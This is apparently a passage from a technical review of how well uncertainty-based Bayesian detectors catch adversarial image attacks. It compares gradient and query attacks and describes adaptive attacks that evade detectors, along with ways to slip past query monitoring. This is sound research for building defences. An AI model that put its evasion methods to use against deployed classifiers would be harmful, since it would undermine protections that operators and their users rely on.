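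Feng and colleagues examined Smith and Gal's code and found errors that explain the result. The test had three groups of images: clean photographs, attacked photographs, and photographs with harmless random noise of the same size. Pixel values ran from 0 to 255, but the code clipped the noisy images to between 0 and 1. Almost every pixel became 0 or 1, so the noisy images became nearly identical, and the network was very certain about them. This inflated the detector's AUROC. A detector that can't tell attacked images from clean ones has an AUROC of 0.5 on those two groups, but its AUROC on the whole test would be 0.75 if half of the harmless images were noisy ones that always got the lowest uncertainty scores.

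The code also left batch normalisation in training mode. Batch normalisation rescales the values inside a network, and in training mode it uses the average and spread of the images the network is processing together. Smith and Gal processed each group separately, so an image's score depended partly on its group. Finally, the code applied softmax twice, the same mistake that weakened the attacks in other Bayesian studies.

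Feng and colleagues corrected the errors and ran PGD for ten steps with a budget of 10/255. As the detector rejected more of the most uncertain images, accuracy on the rest stayed flat or fell, so the detector did no better than random rejection. With 40 steps it did worse, because the network was more certain about attacked images than clean ones. Mutual information had no advantage over predictive entropy.

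### One step and many steps on ImageNet

The most direct comparison of FGSM and MIM comes from tests of LiBRe, the detector that gives a trained network 20 copies of its last block of layers. Deng and colleagues attacked several versions of ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a perturbation limit of 16/255, four times the limit RobustBench uses for ImageNet. MIM took 20 steps of 1/255 with a decay factor of 1. For each Bayesian network, the attacks followed the gradient of the prediction averaged over 20 samples.

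The comparison included LiBRe, a dropout network and two variational networks. One variational network learns a bell curve for every weight, and the other does so only in the last few layers. Only LiBRe had extra training on noisy images. All four detectors used feature variance, which measures how much sampled networks disagree in a late hidden layer.

For comparison, Deng and colleagues also trained a detector called LID, which measures how an image's features are spaced relative to their nearest neighbours. They trained a separate LID detector on examples of each attack and tested it only on that attack, so its scores show how well a detector can do when it has been trained on the attack it needs to detect.

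The table gives AUROCs. DIM is an iterative attack that computes its gradients on randomly transformed copies of the image. For the last column, the attacker computed MIM images on a different network, ResNet-152.

| Detector | FGSM | DIM | PGD | MIM | MIM, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, feature variance | 0.607 | 0.628 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.723 |
| Variational, all layers, feature variance | 0.102 | 0.298 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 0.205 |
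| Variational, last layers, feature variance | 0.029 | 0.021 | 0.943 | 0.996 | 0.200 |
| LiBRe, feature variance | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| Dropout, softmax variance | 0.759 | 0.752 | 0.049 | Not reported | Not reported |
| LiBRe, softmax variance | 0.708 | 0.650 | 0.361 | Not reported | Not reported |
| LID, trained on each attack | 0.846 | 0.762 | 0.999 | 0.997 | Not reported |

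With feature variance, the dropout network detects MIM perfectly but FGSM barely better than chance. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.607 would correspond to detecting about 10% of FGSM images at a 5% false positive rate, and LiBRe's 0.996 to detecting about 98% of MIM images. Without training on either attack, all four Bayesian detectors match the trained LID detector on MIM, but only LiBRe matches it on FGSM.

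With softmax variance, which measures disagreement between the networks' final probabilities, the order reverses. The dropout network detects FGSM moderately well, but its AUROC for PGD is 0.049, so a random clean image has higher variance than a random attacked one about 95% of the time. Deng and colleagues didn't run this test with MIM, but PGD is probably a fair substitute, because the two attacks gave similar results wherever the researchers ran both directly on a network. The largest gap was between 0.943 and 0.996.

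Deng and colleagues argue that a detector should be judged by the attack it handles worst, since an attacker can choose which attack to use. Across ten attacks, including versions with an L2 budget, the lowest AUROC was 0.983 for LiBRe, 0.762 for LID and 0.577 for the dropout network. But they don't report attack success rates or detection rates at a fixed false positive rate, so we don't know how often FGSM or MIM fools the classifier without LiBRe detecting it.

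### What LiBRe's noise training contributes

LiBRe's perfect score on FGSM comes largely from its training on noisy images. When Deng and colleagues gave the two variational networks the same noise training, their AUROCs for FGSM rose from 0.102 to 0.986 and from 0.029 to 0.990. Their scores for PGD were already high and rose only slightly. FGSM changes nearly every pixel by the maximum allowed amount in a pattern that looks much like noise, so a network trained to be uncertain about noise would plausibly be uncertain about FGSM images too.

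This training taught LiBRe to be uncertain about noisy images, whether or not anyone has attacked them. The training noise ranged from 8/255 to 32/255, and a grainy photograph taken in poor light may have noise of this size. The comparison doesn't show whether LiBRe would mistake such photographs for attacks, because all the harmless images in the test were clean. The attacks used a budget of 16/255, well inside the training range, so the comparison also doesn't show how LiBRe does against a budget of 4/255, which is smaller than any noise in its training.

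Noise training alone isn't enough to detect these attacks reliably. When Deng and colleagues trained one copy of the last block on each whole batch, rather than choosing one for each image, the AUROC fell to 0.433 for FGSM and 0.887 for PGD.

The contrast between FGSM and MIM also appeared in face recognition, where the attacker altered a photograph so that its features no longer matched those of another photograph of the same person. With feature variance as the uncertainty measure, dropout networks had AUROCs between 0.794 and 0.889 for FGSM, depending on how Deng and colleagues had trained them, and 1.000 for MIM. LiBRe scored at least 0.999 on both. Detection was easier for the dropout networks than on ImageNet, though, because the attacker switched dropout off to save memory and so never attacked the randomly sampled networks that the detector compared.

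In object detection, where a network must find objects as well as name them, LiBRe scored 0.957 on FGSM and 0.966 on MIM. It also slightly reduced the object detector's accuracy, from a mean average precision of 0.559 to 0.545.

### Why outputs and features disagree

A likely explanation is that an iterative attack pushes the image so far into a wrong class that all the sampled networks give that class nearly all the probability. Their outputs then agree, even though the underlying features have become unusual and differ between networks.

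Softmax makes this possible because it flattens out at high confidence. Suppose two sampled networks each compute the gap between the logits of the same two leading classes. Near the boundary, their gaps might be −1 and 1, which give the first class probabilities of 0.27 and 0.73. Deep inside a class, the gaps might be 7 and 13. The networks disagree three times as much about the gap there, but the probabilities are 0.9991 and 0.999998, a difference of less than 0.001. The network is less certain than this about a typical clean ImageNet photograph (ResNet-50 gets about a quarter of them wrong), so a score based on outputs would rank the attacked image as one of the safest.

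Deng and colleagues suggest a different reason for the weakness of softmax variance, which is that the output layer discards information that helps to measure uncertainty but not to choose a class. That would explain a score near 0.5, where the detector does no better than chance. It would not explain the score of 0.049, which requires attacked images to look reliably more certain than clean ones, or the dropout network's better result on FGSM.

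The DIM results help to separate the effect of the number of steps from that of how deep the image ends up in the wrong class. DIM takes as many steps as MIM, yet every detector in the table performs about as well against it as against FGSM, and softmax variance detects it with an AUROC of 0.752. DIM computes gradients on transformed copies of the image, so it fits the image less closely to the network's response to the untransformed version and may leave it less deep in the wrong class. If so, detection depends on how far the attack pushes the network's prediction rather than on the number of steps itself, although taking more steps usually pushes the prediction further.

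The transfer results fit the same explanation. A MIM image computed on ResNet-152 exploits that network's errors, so it should push ResNet-50 less far. The dropout network's AUROC fell from 1.000 to 0.723 for MIM and from 1.000 to 0.660 for PGD. But many of the transferred images may not have fooled the target, as happened in Dong and colleagues' original experiment. Missing a failed attack does little harm, so the AUROC of 0.723 may understate how well the detector catches images that do fool the target.

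The explanation doesn't account for the variational networks' scores on FGSM, which were far below 0.5 because their features varied less on FGSM images than on clean ones. FGSM's noise-like pattern may weaken the features overall. Variance scales with the square of the features' size, so halving every feature would cut the variance to a quarter, even if the networks disagreed just as much in proportion. Dividing the variance by the squared length of the average feature vector would test this, but Deng and colleagues don't report that measurement.

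### Attacking one network out of ten

Schweighofer and colleagues provide more direct evidence about confidence. They trained ensembles of ten ResNet-18 networks and attacked only one network in each, using FGSM and PGD with a budget of 8/255. They compared images that the attacked network had originally classified correctly with attacked images that fooled it. They didn't test MIM, so PGD again serves as a proxy for it.

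As the explanation predicts, FGSM raised the entropy of the attacked network's prediction, and PGD lowered it below the level for clean images. The entropy of the whole ensemble's averaged prediction rose under both attacks, but only slightly under PGD.

The best detection score depended on the attack. Predictive entropy and expected entropy across the ensemble worked best for FGSM, while measures of disagreement between networks worked best for PGD.

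| | Attacked network, wrong class | Other nine networks, wrong class | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.02 |
| PGD | 0.999 | 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.19 |

FGSM leaves all ten networks in the ensemble with low confidence in their predictions, so entropy is high but the networks disagree little. PGD makes one network predict the wrong class with very high confidence and barely affects the other nine, so the ensemble's entropy is lower and the disagreement is much higher.

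Only two scores did worse than chance at detecting PGD. One was the attacked network's own entropy, and the other combined that network's prediction with the prediction of a single other network. When Schweighofer and colleagues treated low uncertainty as the warning sign instead, the attacked network's own entropy became the best score for PGD. They don't recommend this as a defence, because it relies on knowing that the attack makes the network overconfident.

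These results are less informative about a system that returns the ensemble's averaged prediction. In the example, the average still gives the correct class a probability of 0.81, so the attack on one network doesn't change the system's answer. An attacker who wanted to change it would attack the average. Schweighofer and colleagues expect such an attack to give similar results, since adversarial images often transfer between similar networks. This is doubtful for PGD, because an attack on the average has to fool most of the networks, which removes the disagreement that made the attack detectable.

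### Attacking the averaged prediction

Feng and colleagues attacked the averaged prediction directly. They used predictive entropy as the detection score and measured average selective accuracy, which is the accuracy on accepted images averaged over many rejection rates. They did not test MIM, so PGD, which they ran for 40 steps, is again the closest substitute. The budgets were 0.3 for MNIST, 0.1 for FashionMNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

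A weak attack inflates this measure, so the table also shows the score for rejecting images at random, calculated from Feng and colleagues' accuracy figures.

| Data and network | FGSM | Random rejection, FGSM | PGD | Random rejection, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, dropout | 76.97% | 60.3% | 22.85% | 49.2% |
| CIFAR-10, Bayes by Backprop | 82.38% | 66.0% | 19.78% | 50.0% |
| MNIST, dropout | 83.33% | 54.8% | 24.58% | 50.0% |
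| MNIST, HMC | 86.67% | 60.4% | 63.16% | 49.9% |
| FashionMNIST, HMC | 76.22% | 62.6% | 47.73% | 49.5% |

On CIFAR-10, the dropout network scored 76.97% under FGSM, but it still labelled 26.45% of the attacked images correctly. Even random rejection would have scored 60.3%, and rejecting every mislabelled image first would have scored about 90.8%. Entropy achieved a little over half of the possible improvement over random rejection.

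Under PGD, the same network scored 22.85%, far below random rejection and not much above the worst possible score of about 15%. The detector was rejecting clean images and accepting attacked ones. PGD's objective did not include lowering uncertainty, but raising the loss of the averaged prediction for long enough had that effect.

Random noise did not have this effect. When Feng and colleagues replaced the attacked images with images containing random noise whose standard deviation equalled the attack budget, the dropout network scored 99.35%.

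Feng and colleagues also measured how confident the errors were, using the cross-entropy loss on accepted images, averaged over the same rejection rates. For the dropout network on CIFAR-10, this loss was 2.67 under FGSM and 10.64 under PGD. A classifier that gave all ten classes equal probability would have a loss of 2.30. A loss of 10.64 corresponds to giving the correct class a probability of about 1 in 42,000. The average is high partly because the detector accepts so many attacked images, but the network must also have given the correct class almost no probability on many of them.

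The exception in the table is the HMC network on MNIST. PGD fooled it on almost every image, but its average selective accuracy was still 63.16%, well above random rejection. Its errors were also less confident, with a loss of 4.06 compared with 10.42 for the dropout network on the same data. One possible reason is that HMC samples the posterior more faithfully, so its samples may still disagree on images where dropout samples agree. The HMC network had no such advantage on FashionMNIST, where it scored slightly below random rejection. Both HMC networks had only about 100,000 weights, and nobody knows whether a large one would show the advantage seen on MNIST.

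Deng and colleagues measured softmax variance and Feng and colleagues measured entropy, but both attacked the averaged prediction and found that PGD made output-based uncertainty lower than on clean images. Mutual information has the same problem because it never exceeds predictive entropy. Schweighofer and colleagues found disagreement useful against PGD because the attack directly targeted only one of their ten networks. Feature variance may still work when the averaged prediction is attacked, because the attack pushes only the outputs to agree, not the hidden features.

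### Detection in batches

USAD, which tests a whole batch of queries, also uses hidden features. Zhou and colleagues ran it on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with batches of 50 images that had all fooled the classifier and a false alarm rate of 5% per batch. The iterative attacks took five steps, each a fifth of the budget. MIM wasn't among the main attacks, so the basic iterative method (BIM) and PGD stand in for it. The table shows the share of attacked batches that USAD flagged.

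| Attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 3/255 | 4/255 | 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 81.0% | 84.2% | 85.8% | 98.7% | 100% |
| BIM | 21.9% | 98.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| PGD | 66.3% | 92.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

USAD caught every batch at budgets of 5/255 and above, so whether an attack takes one step or many matters only at smaller budgets. SAMMD, an earlier batch test that compares where the features are centred but not how widely they spread, did much worse, catching 40.8% of FGSM batches and 38.1% of PGD batches at 3/255. Zhou and colleagues found that the features of attacked images were markedly more spread out than those of clean ones. This spread is a different quantity from the disagreement between sampled networks, but the finding supports the idea that attacks leave traces in the features even when the outputs look confident.

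The 81.0% detection figure for FGSM at 1/255 may partly reflect which images the test included. Changing pixels by only one level fools the classifier mainly on images already near a class boundary. These images may have unusual features even without the attack, so a batch of them would differ from a random set of clean images. Comparing each attacked batch with the unaltered versions of the same images would show how much of the detection is due to the attack.

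At 4/255, USAD caught every PGD batch, even when batches had only ten images. It did worse when some of the images were clean. With the same attack and batches of 50, it caught 90.0% of batches when 20 images were attacked and 35.0% when ten were. Measuring only the spread of the features caught 99.8% and 77.8%, with a 6.0% false alarm rate on clean batches. USAD's other component, which measures how the features react to added noise, caught only 6.6% of batches when ten images were attacked, so combining it with the spread evidently made detection worse.

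## How well uncertainty detects gradient-free attacks

MIM can make a classifier so confident in a wrong class that an output-based uncertainty score rates the image as less uncertain than a clean photograph. Most gradient-free attacks stop well before that point, so their images should be easier to detect. The best available measurements support this for detectors that flag low confidence, but a detector based on dropout did much worse on gradient-free attacks than on PGD.

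### A prediction from where the attack stops

The Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump stop at images where two classes are almost tied, which gives an entropy of about 0.69 if those classes share all the probability. A clean image with 99% for one class and 1% for another has an entropy of 0.056, so a threshold between the two values would easily separate them. The classifier should usually be uncertain about images from SimBA and Square Attack too, although changing a single large block of pixels can move an image well past the decision boundary.

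The classifier's uncertainty decreases if a score-based attacker keeps querying after the label changes, as ZOO does with a larger *κ*. In a two-class case, the entropy falls from 0.69 at *κ* = 0 to 0.30 at *κ* = 2.3, and to 0.056, the same as for the clean image, at *κ* = 4.6.

The prediction depends on how confident the classifier is about clean images. If it often gives two dog breeds similar probabilities, a near-tie does not make an attacked image unusual. The prediction also depends on the uncertainty score, because a tie raises mutual information only if the sampled networks also disagree.

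### Boundary images and confident errors on one classifier

*Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) tested eight detectors on the same classifiers, using both gradient-based and gradient-free attacks. The CIFAR-10 classifier was an eight-layer convolutional network with 89.11% accuracy. The attacker knew nothing about the detectors. The detection rates include only images that fooled the classifier.

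Three of the detectors use uncertainty or confidence. KD+BU combines dropout uncertainty with a measure of how densely the training data surround the image's features. A small classifier uses these two numbers to separate clean from attacked images, and the researchers trained a separate classifier for each attack, using examples of that attack. Deep neural rejection (DNR) trains extra classifiers on the network's last layers and flags an image if their combined confidence is low.

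Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2021) designed the third detector, SFAD, themselves and present it in *Revisiting Model’s Uncertainty and Confidences for Adversarial Example Detection*. It also adds classifiers that read the last three layers, plus one that combines their outputs. SFAD flags an image if the added classifiers have low confidence, if a separate output trained to recognise when they should abstain is low, or if the combined label differs from the original network's. Like DNR, it trains only on clean images.

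The table shows detection rates on CIFAR-10, with false positive rates in brackets. The researchers didn't run MIM, so the table uses PGD instead. DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner use gradients, but DeepFool and zero-confidence Carlini–Wagner aim to stop close to the decision boundary. Pixel Attack is a gradient-free evolutionary search that changes a few pixels.

| Attack | KD+BU | DNR (10.0%) | SFAD (10.9%) |
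|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 8/255 | 35.0% (7.3%) | 32.1% | 67.9% |
| PGD, 8/255 | 92.3% (1.0%) | 11.3% | 29.5% |
| DeepFool | 54.0% (1.4%) | 30.2% | 89.6% |
| Carlini–Wagner, zero confidence | 21.1% (4.5%) | 44.2% | 87.7% |
| Carlini–Wagner, high confidence, 16/255 | 29.7% (4.0%) | 27.8% | 33.9% |
| Square Attack | 0.0% (0.0%) | 52.9% | 93.9% |
| HopSkipJump | 28.0% (7.2%) | 38.8% | 95.6% |
| Pixel Attack | 61.9% (8.7%) | 34.2% | 89.8% |

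SFAD's results fit the prediction closely. It catches at least 89% of the images from each gradient-free attack but under 30% of those from PGD. It also catches nearly 90% of DeepFool's images, so the use of gradients isn't what makes PGD hard to detect. The two Carlini–Wagner rows support this, since SFAD's detection rate falls from 87.7% to 33.9% when the attacker aims for a confident error. DNR catches far fewer images overall, but it also does much better on the gradient-free attacks than on PGD.

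PGD fooled the classifier on 99.2% of the test images, and Square Attack and HopSkipJump fooled it on all of them. With SFAD in place, about 70% of PGD images would fool the classifier and escape detection, compared with 6% for Square Attack and 4% for HopSkipJump.

On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the classifier was only 65% accurate, so near-ties should be more common among clean images. As expected, HopSkipJump was harder to detect there, and SFAD caught 69.2% of its images at a false positive rate of 16.4%. SFAD caught only 7.6% of PGD's images at 8/255, less than half the rate at which it flagged clean images.

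Most of SFAD's detections come from its test for low confidence. In a separate experiment on CIFAR-10, Aldahdooh and colleagues measured each of its three tests alone. On Pixel Attack, the confidence test caught 93.1% of the successful adversarial images, the abstention output caught 10.8% and the comparison of labels caught 38.9%. On PGD, averaged over five budgets from 0.05 to 0.4, they caught 58.7%, 27.8% and 0.3%. The added classifiers therefore almost always gave the same wrong label that PGD had produced. This fits the idea that PGD changes the late features so much that every classifier using them makes the same mistake.

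### Why the dropout detector disagrees

KD+BU shows the opposite pattern, detecting 92.3% of PGD's images but only 28.0% of HopSkipJump's. Aldahdooh and colleagues had expected it to work well on HopSkipJump because that attack stops at the decision boundary. They suggest that dropout uncertainty was as low for HopSkipJump's images as for clean ones.

That is hard to reconcile with a near-tie, unless the tie disappears when dropout is on. The attacker probably searched for the boundary with dropout off, which is how classifiers normally run. HopSkipJump's change to the image is tiny and tailored to that one network. The networks that dropout samples have slightly different boundaries, so many of them may still favor the correct class by a clear margin. Comparing predictions with dropout on and off would test this explanation.

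KD+BU learns from examples of each attack, so it can learn to treat unusually *low* uncertainty as the warning sign. Deng and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.049 for dropout's softmax variance on PGD, which would become 0.951 if low variance were treated as the sign of an attack. KD+BU's high score on PGD may come from such a reversal, from its density measure or from both, and the published results don't separate the two effects.

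KD+BU's 0% on Square Attack may understate what it can detect, because its false positive rate was also 0%, meaning the trained detector flagged no images at all. With a threshold that allowed 5% of clean images to be flagged, it might have caught some attacks. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, KD+BU did catch gradient-free attacks, detecting 84.9% of HopSkipJump's images and 70.0% of Square Attack's, compared with 61.2% for PGD at 8/255.

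### Unequal budgets

These attacks changed the images by different amounts. For Square Attack, the review gives budgets between 32/255 and 80/255, depending on the dataset. The SFAD paper reports the same detection rates for CIFAR-10 but gives a budget of 0.1, or about 26/255. Either way, Square Attack had more than three times the budget of PGD at 8/255. HopSkipJump had no fixed budget and looked for a small change.

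MagNet, a detector that doesn't use uncertainty, flags images that an autoencoder (a network trained to compress and rebuild clean images) reconstructs badly. On CIFAR-10, it caught 94.0% of Square Attack's images but only 0.6% of HopSkipJump's. It also caught every FGSM image at 32/255 but only 0.7% at 8/255, so it probably caught most of Square Attack's images because the attack altered them heavily. These heavy changes may have helped SFAD too.

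Feature squeezing smooths an image or reduces its number of colours, then flags the image if the classifier's prediction changes a lot. Images close to a decision boundary should be more sensitive to these changes. The method caught 84.2% of HopSkipJump's images and 8.2% of PGD's, as expected if HopSkipJump stops near the boundary and PGD goes well past it. It caught only 17.8% of Square Attack's images, which may also have been well past the boundary, or whose large blocks of colour may have survived the smoothing. The results are therefore good evidence that HopSkipJump stops where a detector can find its images, but weaker evidence of where Square Attack stops at an ordinary budget.

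### SPSA and MIM on the same network

Deng and colleagues provide a more even comparison, although with only one gradient-free attack. They ran SPSA against LiBRe on ImageNet with a stated budget of 16/255, the same as for MIM. SPSA estimated each gradient from 64 random directions, which takes 128 queries, shifting the pixel values by 0.001 each time. It minimised the correct class's logit minus the highest logit among the other classes. This difference can keep falling after the label changes, so SPSA could move an image well past the decision boundary.

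LiBRe detected SPSA with an AUROC of 0.969, compared with 0.996 for MIM. This difference matters at a strict threshold. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, LiBRe would miss about 16% of SPSA's images at a 5% false positive rate and about 2% of MIM's. On ImageNet, SPSA had the lowest AUROC of any attack that was not designed to evade the detector.

It isn't clear why. SPSA's noisy estimates may have produced weaker attacks that disturbed the features less. If so, some of the missed images may not have fooled the classifier, but Deng and colleagues report no success rate for SPSA, so this can't be checked. The result also can't test the prediction about stopping points, because that prediction concerns the classifier's outputs and LiBRe's score comes from hidden features. The dropout and variational networks have no published score for SPSA.

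Malinin and Gales report that Prior Networks detect "black-box" attacks significantly better than dropout or an ordinary network when the attacker ignores the detector. This is weak evidence about gradient-free attacks, because "black-box" can also refer to images computed on a substitute model with full access to its gradients. Such images can end up far past the target's decision boundary, unlike those from an attack that queries the target and stops at that boundary.

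Random noise is an even weaker substitute for a query attack. Some evaluations of uncertainty methods use salt-and-pepper noise, which turns randomly chosen pixels black or white, as the gradient-free test alongside FGSM and PGD. But this noise doesn't use the target's replies to choose which pixels to change. It is also easier to detect, because it needs large, unnatural changes to alter a label, and because an attacker who adds noise until the label first changes will stop near the decision boundary. A method can do well on noise and still fail completely on an attack, as Feng and colleagues' dropout network did on CIFAR-10.

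There is little direct evidence comparing how well uncertainty detects gradient-based and gradient-free attacks. Deng and colleagues compare MIM with a gradient-free attack on the same network at the same budget, but they include no label-only attack and give no detection rates at a fixed false positive rate. Aldahdooh and colleagues include label-only attacks and give detection rates, but they omit MIM and use different budgets. Neither group tested SimBA. A proper comparison would run MIM, SimBA, Square Attack and HopSkipJump against one Bayesian network at an L∞ budget such as 8/255, and count the images that fool the network and escape detection at a 5% false positive rate. It would also need an L2 version, because SimBA and the standard form of HopSkipJump limit L2 (Euclidean) distance.

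### Attacks that stay closer to real images

In *Less is More*, Garcia, Chen and colleagues found that some label-only attacks stay closer to the manifold of real images than others, which would weaken the premise of uncertainty-based detection. They modified HopSkipJump to choose its search directions on a coarse grid, such as 8 by 8, and then enlarge them smoothly to image size. The resulting changes are more like shifts in shading or colour across broad patches than fine noise.

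Because the distance to the manifold cannot be measured directly, Garcia and colleagues used two indirect measures. Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the features of a set of attacked images with those of the originals, and LPIPS estimates how different each attacked image looks to people from its original. Lower values on both mean greater similarity. The table shows results for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model. Both distances were measured on images from successful attacks within a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. RayS is a label-only attack that searches over progressively smaller blocks of pixels.

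| Attack | Success rate | FID | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 24.0% | 0.262 | 0.696 |
| HopSkipJump, 8 by 8 grid | 22.0% | 0.035 | 0.735 |
| RayS | 30.6% | 0.054 | 0.822 |
| AutoAttack | 56.0% | 0.072 | 1.096 |

HopSkipJump's images are much closer to real ones than AutoAttack's, as measured by FID, when HopSkipJump uses the coarse grid, but further from them when it doesn't. The advantage therefore comes from searching in fewer dimensions, not from avoiding gradients. Using a coarse grid can also lower the attack's success rate. On an undefended CIFAR-10 model, an 8 by 8 grid cut the FID from 0.240 to 0.028 but lowered the success rate after 40,000 queries from 100% to 82.6%. A 4 by 4 grid cut the FID to 0.012 and the success rate to 47.2%.

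The same improvement doesn't appear in LPIPS, where the coarse grid scores slightly worse than ordinary HopSkipJump, though the difference is well within the spread between images. A grid doesn't always lower FID either. On an undefended ImageNet model, a 16 by 16 grid cut HopSkipJump's FID from 1.989 to 0.411, but a 64 by 64 grid raised it to 2.871. Each attack's FID also covers only the images on which it succeeded. An attack that succeeds on 22% of images probably succeeds on the easiest ones, which need the least change, so its FID may look too good next to that of AutoAttack, which succeeds on 56%.

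Garcia and colleagues didn't test an uncertainty-based detector. If their finding holds, it is a bigger problem for some uncertainty scores than for others. Adversarial images that stay on the manifold lie near class boundaries, as ambiguous photographs do. Mutual information could therefore miss them, while predictive entropy could detect them only by also flagging ambiguous clean images.

### Watching the queries instead

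A defender can also detect gradient-free attacks from the queries themselves, because the attacker has to send many related images to the target. HopSkipJump sends at least 100 slightly altered copies of one image in every round, which ordinary users seldom do. The defender can store each account's recent queries and flag the account if too many are nearly identical, regardless of how confident the classifier is about each one.

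GWAD, a 2025 detector, examines the updates, or changes from one query to the next. These can reveal a search even when the images are less alike. During HopSkipJump's binary search, for example, every query lies on the straight line between the original and a misclassified image. Successive updates therefore point in exactly the same direction or in opposite directions, which would almost never happen with the updates between three unrelated photographs.

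This kind of monitoring requires the operator to keep past queries and link them to a user. An attacker may spread the queries over many accounts, and a customer who submits video frames may set off false alarms. Some attacks are also too short to leave much of a pattern. For example, Square Attack can fool a network with just the stripes it starts from.

A transfer attack leaves no pattern of queries, because the target receives only a single image. Uncertainty doesn't reliably detect these images either. Aldahdooh and colleagues computed PGD images at 8/255 on a substitute that differed from their CIFAR-10 classifier only by an added dropout layer. KD+BU's detection rate fell from 92.3% for images computed on the target to 1.9% for the transferred ones. SFAD detected 26.5% of the transferred images, though it had detected almost all of HopSkipJump's.

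## Attacks that also lower the classifier's uncertainty

A detector looks for a side effect of an attack, such as unusual uncertainty, and an attacker who knows about the detector can try to avoid that side effect. Carlini and Wagner (2017) attacked ten detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. One was a network trained to assign adversarial MNIST digits to a separate class. It caught 98.5% of the images from an attack aimed at an undefended network. When the same attack targeted the defended network, it succeeded every time, and the average L2 change to a digit grew only from 2.05 to 2.26.

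### Two aims in one objective

An attacker who has the weights can compute the gradient of the uncertainty score *U* as well as the gradient of the loss. The obvious approach is to combine the two:

$$\max_{x'} \; L(g(x'), y) - \lambda\, U(x') \quad \text{such that} \quad \|x' - x\|_p \le \varepsilon$$

The constant *λ* sets how much weight the attacker gives to lowering uncertainty. The two terms conflict because the classifier has to become less certain of the correct label before it can become confident in a wrong one. The table shows this for two classes, with entropy as the uncertainty score.

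| Probability of the correct class | Loss | Entropy | Objective, *λ* = 1 | Objective, *λ* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.056 | −0.046 | 0.004 |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.325 | −0.220 | 0.073 |
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.000 | 0.624 |
| 0.10 | 2.303 | 0.325 | 1.978 | 2.270 |
| 0.01 | 4.605 | 0.056 | 4.549 | 4.600 |

With *λ* = 1, the attacker wants to reach the bottom row, but the objective falls at first. An attack that follows the gradient from the top row therefore makes the classifier even more certain of the correct class. Any *λ* above about 0.22 has the same effect at this starting point. With *λ* = 0.1, the objective rises all the way, but the uncertainty term has so little weight that the attack hardly differs from an ordinary one.

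Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, call the typical failure "perturbation waste". The attack uses up its perturbation budget pushing the detector's score far below the threshold while the classifier still gives the correct label, or pushing the image further into the wrong class while the detector still flags it. They point out that a value of *λ* that suits the end of an attack may not suit its start, so there may be no single value that works throughout.

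Ledda, Angioni and colleagues found the same pattern in real networks when they attacked dropout networks and ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 (*Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, 2023). Uncertainty rose until the label changed and then fell. They also noticed that saving the first image that fools the classifier, as attacks usually do, is a poor choice here because uncertainty is then near its peak. An attacker would do better to continue and keep the misclassified image with the lowest uncertainty.

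### How the dropout detector fell

In 2017 Reuben Feinman and colleagues proposed a detector based on Monte Carlo dropout. Its score is the softmax variance multiplied by the number of classes. Carlini and Wagner found that it detected 96% of adversarial MNIST images made with FGSM and another simple attack, with a false positive rate below 1%. It detected 75% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 when they used their own stronger attack, which was also not designed to evade the detector.

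Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack treated "adversarial" as an extra class whose logit rose with the uncertainty score. To succeed, an image had to keep that logit from being the highest. The detector still caught 60% of the images. Carlini and Wagner traced the failure to the score, which depends on probabilities and can therefore vary by several orders of magnitude during an attack, so no constant could balance it against the rest of the objective. Stopping at this result would have overstated the detector's robustness.

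The second attempt left uncertainty out of the objective. Carlini and Wagner sampled *K* dropout networks, each with a fixed set of units switched off, and minimised

$$\ell'(x') = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \max\left\{\max_{i \neq t} Z_j(x')_i - Z_j(x')_t,\; -\kappa\right\}$$

where *Z<sub>j</sub>* stands for the logits of network *j* and *t* is the target class. If all the sampled networks output the target class, other random draws probably will too, and their disagreement will be small. The limit −*κ* matters because it stops the attack from working on networks that it has already fooled. Suppose *κ* = 0, and the target class leads by 5 in one network and trails by 1 in another. The average logits already favour the target, but the second network still adds 1 to the loss, so the attack concentrates on that network.

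This attack fooled the dropout defence 98% of the time, but it needed larger changes to the images. The average L2 change rose from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST, and about fivefold to 1.1 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner considered the CIFAR-10 changes imperceptible, but they also said the dropout defence was the only one of the ten that they hadn't completely broken. A change of 1.1 is more than twice the common CIFAR-10 limit of 0.5, so the attack would presumably have failed on many images under that limit. However, they aimed at a chosen wrong class, and an untargeted attack would have needed smaller changes.

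### Changing the label first

Feng and colleagues pursue the two aims one after the other. Their attack, PGD+, takes 40 steps to raise the loss and then 40 steps that only lower the uncertainty, keeping the image within *ε* of the original throughout. In the table of probabilities above, this amounts to crossing the middle row with *λ* = 0 and lowering the entropy only afterwards. The attack uses the network's own prediction for the original image, so it doesn't need the true label. Feng and colleagues chose it after finding that it beat both 80 steps of plain PGD and a weighted sum of the two aims.

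The table compares average selective accuracy under PGD and PGD+. Lower values mean a more successful attack. Rejecting inputs at random gives about 50%, and the lowest possible score is about 15%. Function-space variational inference is a newer method that fits a distribution over the functions a network can compute instead of over its weights.

| Network | MNIST, PGD → PGD+ | FashionMNIST, PGD → PGD+ | CIFAR-10, PGD → PGD+ |
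|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 63.16% → 60.16% | 47.73% → 41.30% | Not tested |
| Dropout | 24.58% → 27.33% | 31.92% → 28.89% | 22.85% → 19.73% |
| Bayes by Backprop | 35.28% → 20.28% | 30.68% → 24.92% | 19.78% → 19.89% |
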